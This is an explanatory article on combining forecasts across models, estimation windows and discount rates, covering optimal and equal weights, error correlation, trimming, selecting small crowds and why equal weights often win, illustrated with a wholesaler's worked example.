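# Combining forecasts across models, sample windows and discount rates, and when it beats a single forecast

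## What is a combined forecast, and what has to be chosen?

A combined forecast, or pool, is a single forecast made from several forecasts of the same quantity, usually as a weighted average. Forecasters use pools in retail, energy, economics and epidemiology, and interest in them has grown for half a century. In *Forecast combinations*, Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022) searched a large index of journals and found that 13.8% of the forecasting papers from 2021 were about combining forecasts.

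Pools are needed because even a simple forecast involves many choices. For example, a wholesaler has ten years of monthly orders and wants to forecast next month's. Orders were 100 a month for nine years and 110 a month for the last twelve months. (Real orders would vary around those levels, but exact figures simplify the arithmetic.) She is considering two models. One forecasts the average of past months, and the other fits a straight line to them and extends it by a month. She can fit either model to the last two years or to all ten. She can also weight every month equally or give older months less weight. If each month gets 95% of the weight of the month after it, the month a year before the newest gets 54% of the newest month's weight.

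| Model and data | All months count equally | Old months fade by 5% a month |
|---|---|---|
| Average, last two years | 105.0 | 106.5 |
| Average, ten years | 101.0 | 104.6 |
| Straight line, last two years | 112.8 | 112.7 |
| Straight line, ten years | 103.7 | 108.2 |

Each of these eight numbers is a reasonable forecast. If the rise lasts, 101 is far too low, but if it came from one large customer who is about to leave, 101 is roughly right and 112.8 is far too high. She could argue for one cell of the table and use that, or average all eight, which gives 106.8.

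### The basic terms

The forecasts that go into a pool are its members. With N members f₁ to f_N and weights w₁ to w_N, the combined forecast is w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w_N f_N, and the weights normally sum to one. Equal weights are 1/N each, or an eighth in the wholesaler's case. Estimated weights are calculated from the members' past errors.

An error is the outcome minus the forecast. If next month's orders come to 108, the ten-year average has an error of +7.0, the two-year straight line −4.8 and the pool of eight +1.2. One month is weak evidence of accuracy, so forecasters summarise many errors. If a member's errors over four months are +1, +3, +1 and +3, their average, the bias, is +2, so the forecasts are 2 units too low on average. Their variance, the average squared distance from the bias, is 1. The mean squared forecast error (MSFE) is the average of the squared errors, (1 + 9 + 1 + 9)/4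 = 5, and it always equals the squared bias plus the variance, here 4 + 1. Another member with errors of −3, +3, −1 and +1 has no bias and a variance of 5. Its MSFE is also 5, so the two are equally accurate by this measure despite their different biases. The square root of the MSFE, the RMSFE, is about 2.2 for both and is in the same units as the orders.

The estimation window is the stretch of past data the forecaster uses to fit a model. A rolling window keeps a fixed number of the newest observations. For example, a 24-month rolling window that covers months 97 to 120 now will cover months 98 to 121 next month. An expanding window keeps every observation, so it covers months 1 to 120 now and months 1 to 121 next month.

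Window length matters because of structural breaks, which are lasting changes in the process that generates the data. The wholesaler's jump from 100 to 110 is one, provided it lasts. Noise is the scatter that no model can predict, and λ is the size of a break divided by the standard deviation of the noise. If orders scatter with a standard deviation of 5, then λ is 2. An average over twelve months has a standard error of 1.4, so the jump is clear. If the standard deviation is 20, then λ is 0.5, the standard error is 5.8, and a rise of 10 may be just noise. A forecast from a short window then rests largely on noise, while a long window includes data from before a break that may be real.

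### Where the idea came from

Most histories of combined forecasts begin with the statistician Francis Galton, who in 1907 analysed 787 guesses from a competition at a Plymouth livestock show to predict an ox's weight once slaughtered and dressed. Wallis (2014), in *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, went back to the worksheets and found a median guess of 1,208 lb and a true weight of 1,197 lb, so the median missed by 11 lb. The mean of all the guesses was 1,197 lb, which matched the true weight. Galton had mistakenly printed a median of 1,207 lb and a true weight of 1,198 lb, and retellings such as *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (2026) still repeat those figures.

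Galton's crowd did well, but that was a single contest to guess the weight of an ox. In the experiments reported in *Wisdom of crowds* (2020), the crowd beat most of its members less than 70% of the time. A single contest also gives no track record for the guessers, so, as Wallis points out, nobody could have computed weights for combining their guesses.

Research in the 1960s introduced weights. According to Clements (2017), Barnard had by 1963 averaged two forecasts of monthly airline passenger miles and obtained a smaller error variance than either forecast had alone. In *The Combination of Forecasts* (1969), John Bates and Clive Granger also used airline passenger data, but they let the two weights differ and set them from each forecast's past errors. They objected to the habit of choosing the better forecast and discarding the other. They granted that this has some merit when the aim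 is to analyse a process, but argued that it is wasteful when the aim is a good forecast, because the discarded forecast nearly always contains information that the chosen one lacks.

Clemen (1989), in *Combining forecasts*, recounts the discussion of a 1974 paper by Newbold and Granger, in which several statisticians objected that if adding a second forecast improved on a model, the model must have been misspecified. The objection is correct, but it does little to weaken the case for combining, which assumes that nobody has found the true process and that different models capture different parts of it. Estimating the weights is still the hard part. Clemen also found that Laplace derived a formula for combining two estimates of the same quantity in 1818, but set it aside because it required knowledge of the error distribution that he did not have.

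### Models, windows and discount rates

The wholesaler can average forecasts across models, sample windows or discount rates. Averaging her two models' forecasts, using all ten years with no discounting, gives 102.4. Window averaging combines the simple-average model's two-year and ten-year forecasts, which gives 103.0. Averaging that model's discounted and undiscounted ten-year forecasts gives 102.8. A two-year window is itself an abrupt form of discounting, because it gives full weight to the latest 24 months and none to earlier data.

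Pooling across models has a more obvious rationale than pooling across windows or discount rates. Bates and Granger wrote that a second forecast can bring independent information by using variables that the first ignores or by assuming a different relationship between the same variables. They warned that assuming a different relationship does not guarantee that the pool will beat its better member. Forecasts from one model estimated over two windows use the same variables and the same form of relationship, and the long window contains all the short window's data. They differ in how fast they react when something changes. Wang and colleagues list structural breaks as a common motive for combining, because forecasts that adapt at different speeds partly offset one another's errors. If pooling over windows or discount rates improves forecasts, instability is the most likely reason.

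Model averaging and forecast combination overlap, and many papers use the terms interchangeably. Model averaging, as Wang and colleagues use the term, is the broader practice of allowing for doubt about the model, particularly when estimating its parameters. For example, a statistician might average the estimated effect of price on orders across five regressions without forecasting anything. Forecast combination starts with finished forecasts, whether they came from a regression, an expert or a model average.

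Weather ensembles are further from combined forecasts. According to the *Fact sheet* of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), the centre produces 51 forecasts at a time: one control run from the best available data, and 50 runs with slight changes to the starting conditions and the model. The aim, according to ECMWF's *IFS Documentation* (2026), is to predict a probability distribution that reflects uncertainty about the present atmosphere and the model. The 50 altered runs are deliberate variations on one model rather than rival theories, and their spread matters at least as much as their average. Pooling forecasts from several weather centres' models would be a forecast combination in the sense used here.

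### Old observations, old errors and old forecasts

Forecasters discount the past in three different places, often with the same formula, and readers easily mix them up.

A forecaster can give old observations less weight when fitting a model. An observation k periods old gets weight proportional to γ^k, where γ, the observation discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. Discounting changes the model's forecast. In the wholesaler's table, γ = 0.95 moves the ten-year average from 101.0 to 104.6.

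A forecaster can give older errors less weight when deciding how much each member of a combination should count. This can change the members' weights but not their forecasts. Suppose member A missed by 6 a year ago and by 1 this month, while member B missed by 3 both times. The mean squared errors are 18.5 for A and 9 for B, so B gets the larger weight. With a performance discount factor, δ, of 0.8 a month, the year-old errors count only 7% as much as the new ones. A's mean squared error then falls to about 3.3 while B's stays at 9, so A gets the larger weight.

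A combined forecast can give less weight to old forecasts that nobody has updated. These are rare with a statistical model that someone reruns every month, but they are a constant problem with human crowds. A volunteer might put the chance of a ceasefire at 30% in January and never return to the question, so that the 30% is still being counted in June. The Good Judgment Project, which recruited volunteers for a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015, handled staleness and skill separately. Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2024), in *Crowd Prediction Systems*, report that for its ordinary teams the project used roughly the newest 20% of forecasts on each question. It then weighted the remaining forecasters by track record and other factors, and the most accurate got about 16 times the weight of the median one. For teams of proven forecasters, it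 kept 53% or 73% of forecasts, depending on the averaging formula.

A forecast's age can also be the only available basis for weighting it. Hassoun, MacKay and Powell (2025), in *Kairosis*, studied forecasts from the public platform Metaculus that did not identify individuals, so they could not weight forecasters by track record. Besides reducing forecasts' weights exponentially with age or keeping only the latest 20%, they propose estimating when opinion last shifted and discounting earlier forecasts. For a question about whether Donald Trump would still be president in 2019, their method found a probable shift in early August 2017. It gave later forecasts weights between 0.8 and 1.0 and earlier ones less than 0.25. Metaculus itself publishes a median that gives recent forecasts more weight, and it lets users "reaffirm" a forecast by entering the same number again under a new date.

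So a phrase like "exponential discounting" tells a reader very little until it is clear what is losing weight.

### Testing a forecast

A model can fit the past closely and still forecast badly, so it should be judged on outcomes the forecaster had not yet seen. In an out-of-sample test, she fits the model on months 1 to 120, forecasts month 121, records the error, adds month 121 to the data and repeats until she has sixty errors. The window, the discount factors and the weights must also be chosen without using the outcomes in the test. Someone who tries thirty values of γ and reports the one with the lowest MSFE over those sixty months has fitted γ to the test data. Atanasov and colleagues avoided this by tuning their cut-offs and weights on the tournament's first three seasons and scoring the result on the 136 questions of the fourth.

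An MSFE is hard to interpret without a benchmark. If a pool has an MSFE of 4.5 and the benchmark has 5.0, the ratio is 0.90, a gain of 10%. The benchmark might be the last observed value, a single model, or the equal-weight average, which is surprisingly hard to beat (researchers call this the forecast combination puzzle). The best single member is also hard to beat, because the forecaster usually learns which member was best only afterwards.

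The standard test of whether a 10% gain could be luck comes from *Comparing Predictive Accuracy* (Diebold and Mariano, 1995). The test statistic is the average over T periods of the difference between the two squared errors, d_t = e₁ₜ² − e₂ₜ², divided by the standard error of that average. If the two forecasts are equally accurate, the expected difference is zero, and in large samples the statistic falls outside ±1.96 about one time in twenty.

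Suppose the average difference is 0.5, as in the example of 5.0 against 4.5, and the monthly differences are independent with a standard deviation of 3. Over 60 months the standard error is 3/√60, or 0.39, so the ratio of the average difference to its standard error is 1.3, well within the range of chance. Over 240 months the same average difference gives a ratio of 2.6, which is hard to attribute to chance. A pool that "does not differ significantly" from its benchmark over five years may therefore be no better, or it may be 10% better but tested on a sample too short to show it.

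Diebold and Mariano's test allows the forecast errors to be biased, non-normal, correlated over time and correlated with each other. Errors from two forecasts of the same series are nearly always correlated with each other, because the forecasts tend to miss the same surprises. The test can also use measures of loss other than squared error.

Forecasts several steps ahead are harder to test. Twelve-month forecasts made in January and February share eleven months of surprises, so their errors are correlated and the standard error has to allow for that. Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017), in *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples*, show that the usual variance estimate is often negative in samples of realistic size. The test uses the square root of this estimate, so it can't be computed when the estimate is negative. The forecaster therefore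 needs an estimator that guarantees a positive variance or some other way to handle such cases.

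## Why can an average beat its best member, and what should go into it?

When the wholesaler's orders came to 108, her eight forecasts missed by 3.6 on average and their equal-weight pool missed by 1.2. Whatever the orders turned out to be, the pool's squared error was bound to be lower than the average of the members' squared errors. A pool is not guaranteed to beat its best member, and does so only when the members' errors differ enough.

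### The guarantee

Call the outcome y, the pool F and a member's forecast fᵢ. The member's error is y − fᵢ, which equals (y − F) + (F − fᵢ). Its square is

(y − F)² + 2(y − F)(F − fᵢ) + (F − fᵢ)²

Now average this over the members, using the pool's own weights. The middle term disappears, because F is the weighted average of the forecasts and their distances from it cancel out. Rearranging what remains gives

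(y − F)² = Σwᵢ(y − fᵢ)² − Σwᵢ(fᵢ − F)²

The pool's squared error equals the members' average squared error minus the spread of their forecasts around the pool. Krogh and Vedelsby derived this for groups of neural networks in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, but it holds for forecasts from any source. For the wholesaler, the average squared error is 16.9 and the spread is 15.5, so the pool's squared error is 1.4.

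If no weight is negative, the spread can't be negative, so the pool is never worse than its average member. If all the forecasts are identical, the spread is zero and pooling doesn't improve accuracy.

The spread doesn't depend on the outcome, so the wholesaler knows in advance how much pooling will reduce the squared error, but not what share of the error that will be. If orders had come to 120, all eight forecasts would have been too low. The pool's squared error would still have been 15.5 lower than the members' average, but that would have meant 173.9 instead of 189.4, a gain of 8% rather than 92%. Pooling would not have reduced the absolute error, since the pool and the average member would both have missed by 13.2. Pooling can reduce the average absolute error only when some forecasts are too high and others too low, which *Forecasting* (2020) calls bracketing, a term it takes from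 Larrick and Soll.

Many people underestimate how much averaging helps. In *The Wisdom of Small Crowds*, Mannes, Soll and Larrick (2012) told 96 adults about five forecasters who missed by 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 on average, and asked how far the average of their forecasts would miss. Sixty-seven answered 30, which is the worst case and occurs only if all five forecasts always fall on the same side of the outcome.

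The identity doesn't guarantee that the average will beat its best member. One of the wholesaler's forecasts, 108.2, easily beat the pool. Siqueira Neto and Fontanari (2022), in *On the efficacy of the wisdom of crowds to forecast economic indicators*, examined 15,455 contests in a long-running survey of US professional forecasters. The mean forecast beat every participant in only 1.5% of the contests and most participants in 67%. They concluded that the crowd's reputation for uncanny accuracy probably comes from selective attention to its successes.

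But beating every member in a single round is a hard test, because in a large panel at least one forecast is nearly always close by luck. A forecaster has to choose before the outcome is known, so it is fairer to compare the pool with the member that has the lowest MSFE over many rounds. The pool beats that member when the average spread is larger than the difference between the members' average MSFE and that member's MSFE.

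### Two members and their correlation

Suppose two unbiased members have error variances σ₁² and σ₂², and their errors have correlation ρ. If member 1 gets weight w, the pool's error is we₁ + (1 − w)e₂, and its variance is

V = w²σ₁² + (1 − w)²σ₂² + 2w(1 − w)ρσ₁σ₂

Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives the weight with the lowest variance, and putting that weight back into V gives the variance itself:

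w* = (σ₂² − ρσ₁σ₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂)

V* = σ₁²σ₂²(1 − ρ²) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂)

Bates and Granger worked out the optimal weights for combining two forecasts in their 1969 paper. The lecture notes *Combination of Forecasts* give two consequences. Two equally accurate members should each get half the weight, whatever their correlation. The optimal pool is also never worse than its better member, because putting all the weight on that member is one of the options.

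Take a better member with an error variance of 1 and a weaker one with 1.5.

| Correlation of errors | Variance of equal average | Optimal weight on weaker member | Variance of optimal pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.93 | 0.30 | 0.88 |
| 0.7 | 1.05 | 0.18 | 0.97 |
| 0.816 | 1.12 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 1.18 | −0.35 | 0.96 |

At a correlation of 0.5, the equal average and the optimal pool both beat the better member. At 0.9, the equal average is 18% worse than the better member, and the optimal pool is 4% better, but only with a negative weight on the weaker member.

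The equal average of two forecasts beats the better member when r² + 2ρr < 3, where r is the weaker member's error standard deviation divided by the better one's and ρ is the correlation between their errors. With uncorrelated errors, the weaker member's error variance can be up to three times the better one's. That limit falls to 1.7 times at ρ = 0.5 and 1.1 times at ρ = 0.9. The optimal pool beats the better member unless ρ = 1/r, when they tie. At higher correlations, the pool gives the weaker member a negative weight.

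*Too similar to combine?* (Radchenko, Vasnev and Wang, 2023) explains why a negative weight can make sense. Highly correlated forecasts tend to miss on the same side, and the weaker one tends to miss by more. So if the better forecast is 100 and the weaker one is 104, both are probably too high. Weights of 1.35 and −0.35 give a combined forecast of 98.6, which is below both.

But these weights are sensitive to small changes in the correlation. If the true correlation is 0.95 instead of 0.9, the optimal weight on the weaker member is −0.95 instead of −0.35, and few track records are long enough to distinguish the two correlations.

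With more than two members, the optimal weights are

w* = Σ⁻¹1 / (1′Σ⁻¹1)

Here Σ is a square table with the members' error variances on the diagonal and their covariances everywhere else, and 1 is a column of ones. Each member's weight is the sum of its row in the inverse of Σ, divided by the sum of all the entries in that inverse. The wholesaler would need to estimate 8 variances and 28 covariances for her eight forecasts, and mistakes in those estimates can easily add more forecast error than the weights remove.

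Many forecasters therefore set negative weights to zero, which is one meaning of "trimming". Radchenko and colleagues give an example of three forecasts with error variances of 1, 3 and 5 and a correlation of 0.9 between each pair of errors. The optimal weights are 1.6, −0.2 and −0.4, which give the combined forecast an error variance of 0.46. Setting the negative weights to zero leaves only the best forecast, with a variance of 1. Limiting each negative weight to −0.1 instead gives a variance of 0.73. The equal average has a variance of 2.57, far worse than the best forecast alone.

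These figures are for a forecaster who knows the variances and correlations. When she has to estimate them, trimming makes the weights steadier but biased, and Radchenko and colleagues found that zero was rarely the best cut-off. In the European Central Bank's survey of forecasters, choosing the cut-off from past data could improve on equal weights by more than 20% for unemployment, up to 20% for GDP growth and more than 10% for inflation.

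### Why members make different errors

An average can beat its best member when the members use different information. Suppose orders depend on price, the weather and noise, which are unrelated and contribute variances of 2, 1 and 1 respectively. A model that uses only price misses the effect of the weather, so its error variance is 1 + 1 = 2. A model that uses only the weather has an error variance of 1 + 2 = 3. Their equal average misses half of each effect, so its error variance is 1 + 2/4 + 1/4 = 1.75, which is lower than either model's. But a single model with both variables would have an error variance of 1. Hendry and Clements (2002) emphasise in *Pooling of Forecasts* that pooling the information is better than pooling the forecasts if the process is stable. Pooling forecasts makes sense when nobody can build the complete model, or when the process keeps changing.

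Members may also be wrong in different ways. Bates and Granger's paper includes two sets of forecasts of an output index for British gas, electricity and water from 1950 to 1965, one from a straight-line trend and one from an exponential trend. Hendry and Clements reworked them. The squared errors total 263.3 for the straight line and 84.4 for the exponential trend. Combining the two with 16% of the weight on the straight line lowers the total to 78.8, even though the straight line is much worse on its own.

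The combination won because the two forecasts had opposite biases, which partly cancelled out. The straight line was too low by 2.1 on average, and the exponential trend was too high by 1.1. When Hendry and Clements corrected each forecast for its own average past error, the exponential trend alone had a total of 77.0, and giving the corrected straight line any positive weight made it worse. Fitting the exponential trend to year-on-year changes reduced the total to 59.0. The 16% weight was also chosen with hindsight, and an equal average would have had a total of about 110. A forecaster whose pool wins because of opposite biases should probably correct them first, then check whether the pool still wins.

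Structural breaks are harder to correct for. Hendry and Clements simulated an outcome that depended on two variables and fitted two models to 20 observations, each using only one of the variables. With no break, the models had MSFEs of 1.20 and 0.63, and the average of their forecasts had an MSFE of 0.29. Then the mean of one variable jumped by one standard deviation in the forecast period. The models' MSFEs rose to 2.52 and 1.64, but the average forecast's rose only to 0.31, because one model's forecasts were now about 1 too high and the other's about 1 too low.

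That result required the two variables to be positively correlated. With a correlation of −0.75, both models' forecasts were too low after the jump, and the average's MSFE of 1.94 was worse than the better model's 1.64.

When the break is in the outcome itself, every model misses in the same direction at first, but the models then recover at different speeds. An average of them can therefore have the lowest error over the long run without being the best forecast in either calm years or the years after a break. Suppose a slow model has a mean squared forecast error (MSFE) of 1 in calm years and 6 in the years after a break, while a fast one has 2 and 3. Their average might have 1.2 and 3.5, which is worse than the slow model in calm years and worse than the fast one after a break. But if the two kinds of year are equally common, the average has an overall MSFE of 2.35, compared with 3.5 for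 the slow model and 2.5 for the fast one.

### Encompassing

A second forecast adds nothing if the first already contains all its useful information. In that case the first forecast encompasses the second, and the optimal weight on the second is zero. The simplest example is a forecast that copies a better one and adds random noise. If the original has an error variance of 1 and the noise has a variance of 0.5, the copy has an error variance of 1.5 and the correlation between their errors is 0.816. This example matches the row of the table above where the weaker member gets no weight.

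You can test whether forecast A encompasses forecast B by regressing A's past errors on the past differences between the two forecasts, B minus A. The slope estimates B's optimal weight. If it is close to zero, the differences didn't help predict A's errors. On a short record, though, an insignificant slope is only weak evidence that A encompasses B.

In a stable process, dropping encompassed forecasts is a good rule for equal-weight pools, which would otherwise give weight to forecasts that add nothing. But Hendry and Clements show that the rule can fail when there are breaks. Economists often use models that pull their forecasts back towards a long-run relationship. In calm times, such a model may encompass a crude model that projects recent changes. If the long-run relationship shifts, the sophisticated model keeps pulling its forecasts towards the old one and misses in the same direction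 for many periods, while the crude model soon recovers. A forecaster who had dropped the crude model would then be without its more accurate forecasts.

### How many members, and how different?

If N members are equally accurate, with error variance σ², and every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the equal average has a variance of

σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/N)

Adding members reduces only the second part, so the variance never falls below ρσ². With σ² = 1 and ρ = 0.5, the variance is 0.75 with two members, 0.60 with five, 0.53 with twenty and 0.50 with an infinite number. With ρ = 0.9, it is 0.90 even with an infinite number.

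Whatever the correlation, averaging two members achieves half of the possible reduction, three achieves two thirds, six achieves 83% and twenty achieves 95%. This helps to reconcile two recommendations from 1978 in Clemen's review. Libby and Blashfield reported that most of the improvement came from the first two or three forecasts, while Hogarth advised using between 6 and 20. How many to use depends on what another forecast costs. The Fuqua School of Business' *Are Crowds Wiser Than Individuals?* describes a similar pattern in a classroom exercise where students guessed the value of the nickels that would fit in a large water bottle. A single guess missed by $45 on average, the average of two by $35 and the average of three by $30.

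Near-duplicates can make an equal-weight pool worse. If two members have uncorrelated errors with variance 1, their average has a variance of 0.50. Adding an exact copy of one raises the variance to 0.56, because that member now has two thirds of the weight. The wholesaler's two-year straight line gives 112.8 without discounting and 112.7 with it, so a quarter of the weight in her pool goes to what is in effect one forecast. Dropping one of the pair would lower the pool's forecast from 106.8 to 106.0.

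But diversity alone isn't enough. Bad forecasts are often very different from good ones, and making members more diverse can make each of them worse. Krogh and Vedelsby trained five neural networks on 200 examples of a simple function, then held back a different 40 examples from each network, expecting the extra disagreement to outweigh the loss of training data. The pool's error stayed the same, and in other set-ups it rose or fell.

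Screening a pool for accuracy and diversity can make it easier to run without making its forecasts much worse. Lichtendahl and Winkler (2020), in *Why do some combinations perform better than others?*, started with the nine methods behind the best combination in M4, a large forecasting competition. They removed methods that were inaccurate or whose errors were highly correlated with those of others. A simple combination of the rest did almost as well as the original.

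Trimming can also mean dropping the highest and lowest forecasts in each round and averaging the rest, which requires no track records. This makes almost no difference to the wholesaler's average, because the extremes of 101.0 and 112.8 are about equally far from the middle. But if someone had typed 1,050 instead of 105.0, the ordinary average would be 225 and the trimmed one 108. The median offers similar protection. It is also at least as accurate as half the panel, because if the outcome is above the median, every forecast below the median was further away.

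### Pooling only the best few

When track records exist, a forecaster can rank the members and average only the top few. Mannes and colleagues tested this on 31,700 estimates of quantities such as distances, prices and temperatures from 40 laboratory data sets, and on about 28,000 professional forecasts of six US economic indicators, made between 1969 and 2009 for six months ahead. Before each round, they ranked the judges on either the previous round alone or their whole record. They then compared the top judge, small crowds of two to ten and the full panel. The table shows absolute errors as a share of the average judge's error.

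| Method | Laboratory estimates | Economic forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Top judge, last round | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Top judge, whole record | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Small crowd, last round | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| Small crowd, whole record | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| Everyone | 0.63 | 0.79 |

In both datasets, following the top judge was worse than averaging everyone. Small crowds clearly beat the top judge, but their advantage over the full panel was modest. In the laboratory data, small crowds matched the full panel on average, and only with seven judges chosen on their whole record did they beat it. Among the economists, three judges were enough to beat the full panel when ranked on the last round, and six when ranked on their whole record.

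Later work also favours selection. According to the Fuqua School of Business, Soll said of the published version of this research that the ten economists with the best records over the previous five quarters beat the whole panel, and that adding more made the average worse. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) compared pools selected from the first thirty forecasts on each question in a forecasting tournament with a pool of all thirty. Ranking the forecasters gave clearer gains than ranking their individual forecasts. Atanasov and colleagues advise managers to move towards small, select crowds, and found prediction markets and polls equally good at identifying elite forecasters.

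A good record may be luck. Suppose twenty forecasters are equally skilled, each with a true MSFE of 1, and their errors have pairwise correlations of 0.5. After eight forecasts each, the luckiest will typically have an MSFE below 0.5. Anyone who then relies on that forecaster will get an MSFE of 1 in future, against 0.60 from averaging the apparent top five and 0.53 from averaging all twenty. Picking five forecasters instead of one therefore avoids most of the harm from a worthless ranking, which is a good reason to choose several even when the records look informative.

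Sung Won Sohn, for example, was the most accurate of about 50 economists in a *Wall Street Journal* survey for the second half of 2005. For the first half of 2006, he ranked 34th on GDP growth and 32nd on inflation.

Mannes and colleagues also looked at 11 economists who had forecast the three-month US Treasury bill rate in all 24 of the newspaper's surveys from 1994 to 2005. The average of all 11 forecasts missed by 0.48 percentage points, and only three of the economists did better. Averaging just the two who had been most accurate in the previous survey gave an error of 0.51 points, compared with 0.47 for the top three and 0.46 for the top six. Averaging six worked best for this panel, but the researchers could see that only after all 24 surveys, and it reduced the error by 0.02 points compared with averaging everyone.

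## How should the weights be set, and why do equal weights so often win?

Averaging the best few members gives those forecasts equal weight and the rest none. In theory, weighting each member by its past accuracy should help, but equal weights often do as well or better. This is called the forecast combination puzzle. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (Qian, Rolling and colleagues, 2015) traces the name to James Stock and Mark Watson, who in 2004 pooled forecasts of output growth in seven developed countries and found the simple average among the best methods.

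### The main schemes

| Scheme | Weight on member i | Uses correlations | Can be negative | Corrects bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 1/N | No | No | No |
| Median | All on the middle forecast, or half on each of the middle two | No | No | No |
| Inverse MSFE | (1/MSFEᵢ) / Σⱼ(1/MSFEⱼ) | No | No | No |
| Bates–Granger | Entry i of Σ̂⁻¹1 / (1′Σ̂⁻¹1) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Granger–Ramanathan with intercept | bᵢ in the regression y = a + b₁f₁ + … + b_N f_N + error | Yes | Yes | Yes |
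| Shrinkage | λ/N + (1 − λ)ŵᵢ | If ŵ does | If ŵ can | If ŵ does |

Equal weights and the median can both be used without data on how accurate each forecast has been in the past. The wholesaler's eight forecasts have an average of 106.8 and a median of 105.8. According to Wang and colleagues, findings differ on which is usually more accurate.

Inverse-MSFE weighting gives two members with past MSFEs of 1 and 1.5 weights of 0.6 and 0.4. Some forecasters raise the MSFEs to a power k before inverting them. With k = 0 the weights are equal, and as k rises the combined forecast approaches that of the member with the lowest past MSFE. A biased member gets less weight because bias raises its MSFE, but the weighting doesn't remove the bias from its forecast.

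Bates–Granger weights use the formula for optimal weights from the previous section, with an estimated covariance matrix Σ̂ in place of the true one. If the errors of those two members have a correlation of 0.5, the optimal weights are 0.70 and 0.30. The weaker member gets less weight than it would under inverse-MSFE weighting because its errors partly repeat the better member's.

In 1984 Clive Granger and Ramu Ramanathan showed that a forecaster can find weights by regressing past outcomes on past forecasts. Zou, Vasnev and colleagues (2025) describe three versions in *A theoretical comparison of weight constraints in forecast combination and model averaging*. Method A lets the weights take any values. Method B makes them sum to one, which reproduces the Bates–Granger weights. Method C adds an intercept to method A, which can correct the error if, for example, every forecast is 2 units too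 low on average. Granger and Ramanathan preferred method C. It always fits the past at least as well as the other two because it has the fewest restrictions, but with eight forecasts it estimates nine numbers, compared with seven for method B.

When the members are unbiased, making their weights sum to one prevents the pool's average error from varying with the level of orders. If the weights sum to 0.9 instead, a pool without an intercept will be about 10 too low when orders are 100 and 11 too low when they are 110. An intercept can remove the average shortfall but not the way it varies with orders. Since high orders tend to follow high orders, the pool's errors then become correlated from month to month, even if the members' errors are not.

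Zou and colleagues also point out that requiring weights to be non-negative and sum to one is mathematically the same as lowering some of the estimated covariances and then calculating optimal weights with negative values allowed. The requirement therefore also corrects for covariances that may be overestimated.

When the forecasts come from statistical models, a forecaster can weight the models by how well they fit the data instead of how well they have forecast. Akaike weights are proportional to exp(−AIC/2), where AIC is the Akaike information criterion, a score that rewards fit and penalises extra parameters. Wang and colleagues cite work in which combining forecasts with these weights beat using only the model with the best AIC.

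### What a wrong weight costs

Take two unbiased members with errors e₁ and e₂, and let w be the weight on member 1. Moving the weight from its optimal value w* to w adds (w − w*)(e₁ − e₂) to the pool's error. At the optimum, the pool's error is uncorrelated with e₁ − e₂, because otherwise she could reduce it by moving some weight from one member to the other. The variances of the two parts therefore add up:

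V(w) = V* + (w − w*)²D, where D = σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂

Let D be the variance of the difference between the two forecasts' errors. A wrong weight increases the combined forecast's error variance by D times the square of the mistake in the weight. Small mistakes therefore do little harm, and a mistake of 0.2 adds four times as much variance as a mistake of 0.1.

Equal weights make the same mistake every time, at a cost of (w* − ½)²D. Estimated weights scatter around w*. Their average cost is Var(ŵ)D, provided that they are right on average and that the past errors behind them are independent of the next ones. Estimated weights therefore win only if

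Var(ŵ) < (w* − ½)²

Finding ŵ amounts to a regression with one coefficient, so after T past errors its variance is roughly V*/(TD). Setting the two sides equal gives the number of past errors at which estimated weights break even:

T = 4σ₁²σ₂²(1 − ρ²) / (σ₂² − σ₁²)²

With ρ = 0.5 and error variances of 1 and 1.5, the formula gives 4 × 1.5 × 0.75 / 0.25 = 18. With variances of 1 and 1.1, it gives 4 × 1.1 × 0.75 / 0.01 = 330. The formula is a large-sample approximation for a stable process with errors that are independent over time. If the errors are also normally distributed, the exact values are 20 and 332.

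Eighteen monthly errors take a year and a half to collect, and 330 take more than 27 years. Waiting that long would also improve the forecast little. When the variances are 1 and 1.1, the optimal weights are 0.55 and 0.45, and knowing them exactly would lower the MSFE by only 0.3% compared with equal weights. After 60 months, the estimated weight would still have a standard deviation of 0.11, so a forecaster who should use 0.55 could easily end up with 0.4 or 0.7.

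The same approximations give the expected MSFE of each scheme at ρ = 0.5.

| Error variances | Past errors | Optimal weights, if known | Equal weights | Inverse MSFE | Estimated optimal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1.5 | 18 | 0.882 | 0.931 | 0.906 | 0.931 |
| 1 and 1.5 | 60 | 0.882 | 0.931 | 0.898 | 0.897 |
| 1 and 1.1 | 60 | 0.785 | 0.787 | 0.789 | 0.798 |
| 1 and 1.1 | 330 | 0.785 | 0.787 | 0.786 | 0.787 |

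Inverse-MSFE weights do well here even though they ignore the correlation. Their target is 0.6 rather than the optimal 0.7, but their sampling variance is about a quarter of that of the estimated optimal weights. With short records, the lower variance more than makes up for the bias.

The case for equal weights is even stronger in Bates and Granger's airline data. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (Liu and Vasnev, 2026) reprints the twelve monthly errors for 1953. The two forecasts have MSFEs of 196 and 188, and their equal average has an MSFE of 150.0. The best fixed weights in hindsight, 0.475 and 0.525, would have lowered that only to 149.9. If those twelve months showed the true variances and correlation, estimated weights would need about 1,400 months of data, or 118 years, to break even with equal weights.

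### More members, more to estimate

Every extra member adds another weight to estimate. Elliott and Liao (2025), in *Combining Forecasts – On Why Averaging beats Optimal Linear Weights*, give the expected MSFE of estimated optimal weights, in the conditions that suit them best, as

V*(1 + (N − 1)/T)

With 60 past errors, estimating the weights raises the MSFE by about 1.7% for two members, 6.7% for five, 12% for eight and 32% for twenty. The approximation behind these figures understates the increase when N is large relative to T. For twenty members with normal errors, the exact increase is 48%. If the wholesaler has five years of monthly errors for her eight forecasts, the MSFE under equal weights has to be at least 12% above the optimum before estimating the weights is worthwhile.

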